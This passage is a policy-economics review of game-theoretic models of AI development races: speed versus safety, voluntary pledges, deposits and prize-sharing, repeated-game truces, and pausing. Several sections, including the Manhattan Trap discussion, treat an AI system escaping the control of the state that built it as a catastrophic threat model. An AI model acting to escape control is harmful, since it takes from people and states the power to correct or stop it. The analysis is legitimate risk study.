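| Each knows everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning their rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk if enmity is low. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. For example, if the maximum capability is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

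Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, since both reduce the danger in most cases. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which can make teams more careful but also makes agreements harder to reach.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the same trade-off in terms of how each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

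They also find a critical market size. Below it, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. Above it, the expected value is negative, yet firms race anyway. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a catastrophe costs each firm 20, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Arriving first is then worth 6 − 8, or −2, and losing to a rival is worth −8. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather be first. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that firms race "because other firms are racing." Like a company in a prisoner's dilemma, such a firm could race and still sincerely want a rule that binds everyone.

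Limits on computing power have mixed effects in this model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, firms can put extra resources into safety as well as speed, so a cap on compute could make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also lead private competitors to be more careful.

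### What a promise can change

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful". But on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised safety controls and audits.

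Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance only to 54%. If one rule set every lab's pace to maximise the labs' joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would be about 6%, even with safety spending at 5%.

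A voluntary pledge to keep to that slower pace would fail in the model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. The calculation behind this is a good test of the fourth premise. The labs' joint profits are highest when one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, since the delay only postpones those profits by a month. A racing lab would need a cut of 8.3 points to wait another month. It counts only the third of the hazard that falls on itself, which raises the required cut to 0.75 points, and the fear of losing the market to a rival adds the other 7.5.

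In the model, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 12% if arriving early no longer helped a lab win the market, and to 33% if labs still competed for the market but each took into account all the hazard from its own research. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added, so they would slow to the coordinated pace on their own. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

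These figures illustrate a mechanism and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their compute on research. That choice largely determines how much of the race the contest explains. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, competition for the market accounts for about 44% of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65% in the main case. (Both are averages, because the answer depends on which of the two causes one removes first.)

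How much one lab can achieve alone depends on whether its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of labs and on how much winning the market is worth compared with what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With two labs, the rival always slows somewhat in response to a small step toward restraint. With three, the rivals slow only if winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless, and with four, more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up.

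So the fourth premise doesn't always hold. If a developer has few competitors and they believe its commitment to caution, its caution can reduce the risk by more than its own share. But the commitment has to be hard to reverse, which brings back the third premise. These models show what happens without enforcement, but none shows that enforcement is impossible.

### When the most reckless sets the risk

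Mattias Polborn, who also worked on the budget model, reached a more pessimistic result in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they destroy everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore gives up power without making anyone safer, so it loosens its own restrictions to match.

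All players end up equally reckless, even if some want to win much less than others, and the player that most wants to win determines how reckless they all are. Everyone taking the maximum risk is always an equilibrium. Whether a safer one also exists depends on whether the player that most wants to win would be tempted to take more risk.

Competition can lead developers to take a large risk of ruin for a small prize. Suppose ruin is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of ruin rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. A developer with no rivals would take no risk. With two developers, the result depends on how much a small loosening of restrictions improves a developer's chance of winning. If loosening them by 1% raises that chance from 50% to about 50.7%, even the safest equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of ruin. If the same step raises it to about 57%, the chance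 of ruin is 42%.

Suppose the risk in the sharp contest has reached 10%. Loosening restrictions by another 1% adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk, and the expected gain from a better chance of winning is about six times the expected loss from that added risk. The two balance only when the risk reaches 42%, which is why the players go so far. A small prize can therefore sustain a dangerous race, provided that being slightly ahead makes a big difference to who wins. So Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reasons for doubting that small leads are decisive damage the racing argument more than their warnings about the dangers of a race do.

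Two rivals are the worst case in Polborn's model, as long as the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from ruin. In the sharp contest, the chance of ruin falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five, because a slight edge is less likely to beat four rivals than one. In the other models, more competitors usually mean more danger. The results differ mainly because the danger adds up differently. In Gan's main case, each additional lab is responsible for a smaller share of the total hazard, so it has less reason to slow down. In Polborn's, the player that goes furthest faces the full increase in risk however many others there are. The case for merging AI companies therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the industry's combined activity or from its most reckless member. In the second case, a merger that leaves exactly two companies could be a poor outcome.

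### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two sides that can each deploy AGI. If the AGI is safe, the first side to deploy it takes everything. If not, both sides are ruined. Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a side's payoff by 8, and ruin lowers each side's payoff by 100.

The side that deploys first gets 80% of the value of AGI, minus 8, minus an expected loss of 20 from ruin. The other side gets nothing and has the same expected loss. Because a side faces that loss whether it goes first or second, the loss doesn't affect its choice. It will deploy once AGI is worth more than 10, although it makes an expected profit only above 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". At a value of 20, for example, going first is worth −12 and going second −20.

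If the loss from ruin rises from 100 to 150, both sides still deploy at a value of 10, but they now need a value of 47.5 to break even. The greater danger only widens the range of values at which they deploy at an expected loss. Tan therefore expects small disasters to do little good. A frightening accident may convince both sides that ruin would be worse than they thought, but they would still deploy at the same value.

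An accident could speed the rivals up if each believes that it is the more careful one. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Winning the race then also seems to protect the world, and each side deploys at a value of 3.75 instead of 10. If an accident raised the loss they expect from ruin to 150, they would deploy at about 0.6. But an accident might also teach both sides that AGI is less likely to be safe than they had assumed. If their estimate fell from 80% to 40%, the value at which they deploy would double from 10 to 20. So accidents can restrain rivals somewhat even in this model, though not nearly enough to close the gap.

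Tan proposes changing the payoffs by having a regulator require a deposit from each developer. A developer would forfeit its deposit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. It would have to forfeit the money before any catastrophe, since afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it. In the example, an authority that counted the losses of both sides would wait until AGI was worth 60. To make a developer wait that long, the deposit would have to be 200, twice the loss each side would suffer from ruin. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the loss from a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits also help. A deposit of 50 would make a developer wait until AGI was worth 22.5 instead of 10.

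The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received about 42% of the value of AGI, the sides would also wait until it was worth 60, and with an equal split neither would gain anything by being first. But the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after winning, and if AGI gives the winner as much power as Tan assumes, nobody could force it to. Because of this commitment problem, prize-sharing works best where the prize is commercial and courts can still enforce a contract.

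The expected loss of 20 cancels out only if the rival will deploy AGI even when this side waits. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −12, so a side that trusts its rival to wait should wait too. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, on the grounds that the race has already begun, and contrasts this with a RAND model in which both sides still have a choice and restraint can be the better one if the danger is great enough. The suicide region explains why a side would deploy if it was sure that its rival was about to, but not why it should be sure of that.

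### Choosing once

All five models give developers little chance to respond to one another. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' contest each choose a safety level once. The firms in the budget model choose how to divide their resources, and a promise to be careful changes what rivals do only if they believe it. Gan's labs each commit a fixed share of compute to research for the whole takeoff. Polborn's players mostly move at the same time, and in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game.

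Real AI companies release new models every few months and can change their budgets between releases. A company that sees a rival speed up can do the same, so breaking a truce may gain the rival only a short lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any moment, and evenly matched competitors may both pause when they are not too far above the safety threshold, though they race when they are further above it. The one-shot models fit best when a single move could decide the race before anyone can respond, such as deploying a system that really gave its owner a decisive advantage.

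## The argument that shared danger makes restraint rational

An AI system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. Racing for this decisive advantage may seem necessary, but it is therefore dangerous even for the winner. If the danger is great enough, racing is no longer a dominant strategy. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

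Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. They borrow two assumptions from supporters of a race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and want above all to survive. They argue that, on those assumptions, a race threatens a state in three ways. Its rivals would have reason to attack its data centres before it could finish. It could also lose control of the system, since a decisive advantage requires extremely fast growth in capabilities, which is when loss of control is most likely. Finally, the few people who controlled the system could use it to overturn the state's political order.

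In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that past arms races carried the risks of war and of being overtaken, but not the risk of losing control to the weapon. They also write that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This matters in a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

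Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that understands the danger of superintelligence builds it anyway. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if the project also has a 15% chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk from building rises to 23.5%, and holding back is safer.

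Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far-from-perfect inspections could sustain an agreement, because a state needs only enough confidence in its rival, not certainty. In their example, though, the United States would have to be more than 90% sure that China wasn't building superintelligence, or more than 76% sure once the risk of war is included. They also describe how bad losing control would be but take no position on how likely it is. Their third danger may deter states less than the other two, since the people deciding whether to build could be among those who would gain power at home.

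Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, also finds an equilibrium in which developers cooperate, but the payoffs in the model don't include catastrophe. Instead, developers gain from sharing what they learn and feel less secure as their rivals get more capable. They can keep cooperating if sharing is valuable enough, audits are cheap enough and punishments are severe enough, but Young warns that without intervention the race may become a prisoner's dilemma. The result therefore supports changing the payoffs, but it doesn't show that danger has already changed them. The proof is also only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that assumes everyone sees every breach, whereas audits in the model catch 80% of them.

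### How dangerous a race has to be

Some supporters of racing accept that AI could be ruinous but doubt that the risk is high enough to deter anyone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI is the same as "firing" it. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

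The essay uses a simple model. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both get 0. If one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, and losing control is a disaster for both. A safe win takes from the loser as much as it gives the winner. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. Suppose winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. With a 5% chance of disaster, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, the same choice is worth 0.8 − 1.8, or −1, which is worse than mutual restraint.

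| Chance of disaster 20% | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

The change from one game to the other comes when the chance of disaster reaches 10%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the change comes at 50%, which is the case Ash's figure fits. If disaster is 99 times as bad, it comes at 1%. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

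An agreement becomes possible once the chance of disaster passes 10%, but just above that mark the two sides would need almost complete trust. At an 11% chance of disaster, each side has to be 90% sure of the other before restraint is its better choice. At 15% it has to be 63% sure, and at 20%, 44%. The essay is right that the 10% mark doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, but the amount of trust needed does. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of disaster would rise from 44% to 62%.

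The figure of nine is an assumption. One reader of the essay questioned it, arguing that building superintelligence quickly could let the person in charge live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who valued winning that highly would race at much higher levels of risk.

### Two states and four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest model of this kind. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1. The loser gets 1 minus the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when that advantage is 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer harm, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. The winner loses control 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused.

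Racing also speeds up a state's development, by as much as 0.15 on the scale that measures the capability gap. How much this helps depends on technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably the more capable state wins. When uncertainty is low (0.1 in the model), a state that races while an evenly matched rival pauses wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

Suppose the winner takes everything. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. If the harm from losing control is 1, a state that races alone can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so it races even if the other pauses. If the harm is 2, racing alone gives it an expected 0.45, so it pauses as long as the other does. Racing alone and pausing together are equally good for it when the harm is about 1.6.

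A second threshold determines whether a state would pause even if its rival raced. Pausing alone cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but it also cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, because the state's superintelligence would be safe if it won. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only when the cost of disaster is above 8.9. The thresholds change when one state is ahead.

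| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Trust game | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The trust game is a stag hunt. The laggard races alone only when the frontrunner is well ahead. At a lead of 0.2, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which tempts it to take the risk. The frontrunner still wins 62% of the time without racing, so under these assumptions it prefers to stay safe.

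A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their equations, though, one state always builds it, so the variable measures how much luck affects who wins.

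The results depend heavily on the assumed 15% chance of disaster, which comes from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction in these surveys are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents give at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. The surveys asked about the total risk from AI, not how much racing would add. If racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5% chance of disaster, the cost of disaster at which two evenly matched states could agree to pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

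The result depends just as much on how the model treats a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of disaster. That is closer to perfectly safe pacing than to a moratorium. If the careful route still had a 10% chance of disaster, racing would add only five percentage points of risk, and the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, and was worth no more to a state than losing safely, the threshold would be 5.7. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the same figure for a 15% risk, since a pause there also means that nothing happens. So the model shows that self-interest can support restraint, but under less generous assumptions the danger would have to be greater.

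### Why models disagree about whether danger deters

The previous section compared two models. In Tan's model, the prospect of a worse disaster deters nobody, but in a model from the research organisation RAND, it can deter states. Disaster harms states equally in both models, but the models differ in what a state expects its rival to do.

In the RAND model from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI, and both bear a shared cost if either accelerates. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that accelerating while the rival stays on the baseline path raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%. Accelerating is worth an extra 20 on average, before the shared cost. If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost whatever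 it does, so it accelerates too and gains the 20. If the rival stays on the baseline path, accelerating still gains the country 20, but it also causes a cost that both countries would otherwise have avoided.

Restraint is therefore the better choice when the shared harm, multiplied by the probability that the rival will restrain itself, is more than 20. If the harm is 30, a country has to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will restrain itself. If the harm is 100, it has to be only more than 20% sure, so greater danger makes an agreement easier. But if a country is certain that its rival will accelerate, restraint is not the better choice, however great the harm.

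Tan makes that last assumption, so the threshold of 10 in the previous section's example stays the same whatever the loss from ruin. If a side instead thought there was an even chance that its rival would hold back, it would wait until AGI was worth 22.5. Raising the loss from ruin by half would then make it wait until AGI was worth 28.75. Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons resembles this second case. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike first.

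Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's carefulness matters and that a careful state might win, so restraint does some good even against a rival that races. If the danger is great enough, the states in their model pause even without trusting each other.

| Model | What restraint achieves if the rival races | What it achieves if the rival restrains itself | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
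| Tan | Nothing | Not considered | None on when rivals deploy |
| Abraham and colleagues | Nothing | Avoids the shared cost | Less trust needed |
| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers the risk a little | Avoids the risk | Less trust needed, and eventually none |

The RAND model would give a similar result if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose one accelerating country caused a harm of 30 and two caused a harm of 60. A country that joined its rival in the race would then gain 20 but suffer 30 more in harm, so it would hold back even if its rival didn't. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China sabotage each other in a simple version of the race. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root adds risks that accumulate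 and fall on both countries.

Whether shared danger persuades a state to hold back depends on how much of that danger its restraint could prevent. Restraint may prevent very little when a rival is days from deploying AGI, but a good deal more when both states are still setting next year's budgets.

### When actors disagree about the danger

Actors respond to the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. In the example where disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%. B expects to gain by racing alone, so it will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it races too, since it expects −1.8 from racing and −2.6 from holding back. The truce fails even though A would have kept it. For a truce to hold, both sides have to take the danger seriously, and each has to know that the other does.

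Roussel and colleagues think people have come to see losing control of AI as a greater harm. They point to a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to a declaration later that year in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. But the thresholds depend on how bad losing control is relative to the value of winning, and leaders may now value winning more too. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and someone who believes this and doubts that AI could escape control is not in a stag hunt.

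Even if most actors judge the danger correctly, the most optimistic one may decide for all of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, and Tan applies it to developers who each believe that only they can build AGI safely. Suppose five developers could each take a dangerous step, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. To bring it down to 10% for five developers, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 2%.

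Even a developer that fully trusts its four rivals' intentions can be only 66% sure that none of them will take the step by mistake. Real developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes are probably correlated. That makes it less likely that at least one of them misjudges the step, but more likely that they all do.

If at least three of the five developers had to agree before anyone took the step, the chance of a dangerous mistake would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but any one developer could then block a safe step. If each had a 10% chance of misjudging a safe step as dangerous, the group would block 41% of safe steps. A majority vote avoids both kinds of mistake fairly well, provided that the developers who lose the vote accept the result.

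### What safety is worth, and whether slowing down provides it

A society that accepts that the danger is real still has to decide how much to give up to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

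In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if a country gives no weight to future generations. So a country doesn't have to be altruistic to want much more safety. But it can be sure of reducing only the risk its own developers create. If half the risk comes from abroad, removing all of the domestic risk is worth only half as much as removing all of the risk, unless other countries respond by becoming more careful too.

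*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, growth can make people better off only up to a limit, and a planner acting for society accepts very little risk however much AI speeds up the economy. If it loses value slowly, the planner accepts much more, and the amount rises with the growth on offer. The first case supports the view that disaster is many times as bad as winning is good, at least for someone who wants AI for the wealth it brings. It applies less well to a state that wants to be ahead of its rival, because being ahead may be just as attractive when both are rich.

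Holding back also has risks if the world is already dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes the danger of being at a certain level of technology from the danger of moving to a new one. Suppose civilisation must pass through a period in which the chance of disaster is 1% a year. If this takes 40 years, the total chance of disaster is 33%. If faster progress shortens it to 20 years, the chance is 18%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the yearly risk would continue forever and disaster would eventually be certain.

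When the danger comes from taking new steps, speed may not change the total risk. Ten experiments that each have a 2% chance of ending in disaster carry a combined risk of about 18%, whether they take ten years or twenty. Stopping avoids the risk from the remaining experiments, while rushing increases the total if it makes each one riskier. At 4% each, the total rises to about a third. People who argue for racing usually assume that careful developers lose time, which suggests that AI is at least partly a case where rushing makes each step riskier.

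In the 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, partly because richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. This is a good argument against a permanent ceiling on technology, but a much weaker one against pacing AI. In the earlier version, they show that the benefit of faster growth depends on speeding up everything that affects the risk together. If safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero.

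They also assume that a single planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Rival developers have no such planner, and getting richer doesn't create one. Each may be willing to give up more for safety but still be unable to achieve it alone.

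## Keeping a common pace over time

Rivals that can't bind one another can still each hold back for as long as the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, restraint by both companies was worth 3 to each, racing alone was worth 4, and a race between them was worth 1 to each. Suppose they play that game every year, and each follows what game theorists call a grim trigger, racing forever once the other breaks the truce. A company that breaks the truce then gets 1 more in the first year than if it had kept it, and 2 less in every year after that. If the company cares more than a third as much about each year's payoff as about the previous year's, it does better by keeping the truce, even though racing would be its dominant strategy if they played only once.

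The punishment for a breach can be temporary. If the companies race for one year and then go back to restraint, the truce still holds as long as they value next year at least half as much as this one.

A large enough reward for cheating can undo this restraint. If a year of racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, next year would have to matter at least 78% as much as this year for restraint to hold, even with the grim trigger. A known end date also undoes it. Both companies race in the final year because there is no later punishment to fear. Since they will race then whatever happens, they have no reason to hold back the year before either, and the same logic applies to every earlier year. A company that expects next year's AI to settle the contest for good has the same incentive to race now, because it expects no later round in which it could be punished.

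### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the yearly rounds with two firms that watch each other continuously and can change their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. Each unit of a firm's own development raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's development lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Disaster ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends only on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

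Their main example sets α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and the discount rate on future profits at 3. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, a firm's own racing adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's racing subtracts 10% a year, and the firm discounts future profits at 30% a year.

The hazard in the example grows with distance above the threshold. To compare it with the profits, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a permanent race worth the same to the firms. Here it is 0.9, or 9% a year.

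A stream of profits that starts at 1 is worth 1 ÷ (discount rate + hazard − growth rate). If both firms start level on the threshold and pace along it, their profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so each firm gets 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.4. If both race, profits grow at 1 but the hazard is 0.9, so each gets 1 ÷ (3 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.345. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, to the growth rate, which isn't enough to offset the hazard of 0.9.

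The calculation is different for a firm whose rival will race whatever the firm does. If the firm slows down, its own development no longer offsets the damage from its rival's, so it loses (1 − g)α, or 1.0, of growth, which is more than the hazard it avoids. These two quantities are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
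| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing by both firms whatever their positions |

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how long to keep advancing before it waits. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance as the threshold rises. The theorem covers firms that respond only to their current positions, but more elaborate threats don't always prevent racing. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, level firms on the threshold race in every equilibrium.

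*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler repeated race with the same three regions. In each round, two players each choose between a safe step and an unsafe one that is 1.5 times as long and has a higher immediate payoff. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize, but a winner who took unsafe steps risks a setback. If each player must be either safe or unsafe throughout, unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the risk of a setback is below about 51%, and safe play is the only one when it is above about 92%. Between those levels, both are equilibria. Only the winner can suffer the setback, so the three regions don't depend on a disaster that both sides share.

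### Slowing down first

The example's effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs, so the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or a year of full-speed development. If it slows to the pace of safety, its rival catches up in two years. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead in exchange for two years of safety. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader in this case, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

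The loss is only about 1.5%. If the rival paces once it has caught up, slowing down is worth about 0.370 by the same formulas, a gain of 7%. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will pace too. In the one-shot stag hunt from the opening section, each company had to be more than 50% sure. The payoffs there were different, but a firm that can start racing again also has less to lose by trying. The leader can't tell whether its rival will cooperate until the rival has caught up, because the rival will race until then either way.

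A grim trigger can sustain the truce from there. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α. Under that condition, a firm facing a rival that races does best by racing too, so its threat to race is credible. Permanent pacing is then an equilibrium exactly when both firms would earn at least as much from it as from a permanent race. In the example, a firm that breaks the truce ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.4.

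If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, the threat of an endless race may no longer be credible, because a firm with a lead might prefer to slow down even if its rival didn't. But the firms don't need the threat then, because pacing is an equilibrium without it, as the last row of the table shows.

A truce can be permanent only if both firms do better by pacing than by racing at every capability level they will reach. If a firm is content to pace today but expects to reach a level at which racing would be far more profitable, the truce can't be permanent, though the firms might still keep a temporary one.

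Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is constant and firms are patient enough, they can both earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns developing above the threshold. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will come. The firms in the main example are too impatient for this. But a stable arrangement between AI companies could still involve a good deal of danger, and outsiders might see only that the companies had stopped fighting.

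Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because pacing becomes more profitable when firms can safely move faster, and racing offers less extra growth. If the threshold rose at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and with a constant hazard of 0.9, racing regardless of the firms' positions would no longer be an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps less if the hazard starts from zero at the threshold. When safety nearly keeps up, racing firms stay close to the threshold for a long time, so a race can remain an equilibrium if the hazard grows slowly enough with distance from it.

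### When safety is too far behind

So far we have assumed that the firms start on the threshold. If they start above it, they have to pause until safety catches up. During the pause, their profits stop growing while the danger continues.

How long a pause the firms will accept depends on how the danger is spread above the threshold. Suppose it is 9% a year at every point above it. In the example, level firms would then pause for at most about 15 months, which is enough to make up for seven and a half months of full-speed development. If they were further above the threshold than seven and a half months of development, both would race. A greater danger would make them more patient, but no constant danger, however great, would persuade these firms to pause for more than about three and a half years, because if it were very high they probably wouldn't survive the wait.

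The firms would be far more patient under the hazard Fudenberg and Koh use in the example, which is 6.4% a year for each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold. Under that hazard, each month of waiting makes the next month safer. Even at three years' worth above the threshold, where the hazard starts at 19% a year, the firms would prefer a six-year pause (worth 0.247) to a race (worth 0.220).

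So starting early can affect whether the companies agree to a pause, as well as how long it lasts. If they let the gap grow too wide, they may no longer want a truce, even though the danger is greater than when they would have accepted one.

### Stopping for good

Firms that can restart at any time can break a shared pause or punish another firm for breaking it. *Racing to Ruin* rules out both by assuming that stopping is permanent. In the August version, Fudenberg and Koh justify this assumption by noting that a company that abandons development may find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. In this model, the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

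The argument starts with a firm whose rival has just stopped level with it. At some point, even this firm would stop, because the danger of going further would outweigh the profit. Either firm can then end the race by stopping, since it knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. The argument also works for more than two firms, because each one that stops leaves the rest with the same choice, until the last one prefers to stop too.

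Before that point, the firms can't simply agree to stop together, even if each can see exactly what the other is doing. If one stops, the other gains by continuing alone for a while, so each wants to stop slightly later than its rival.

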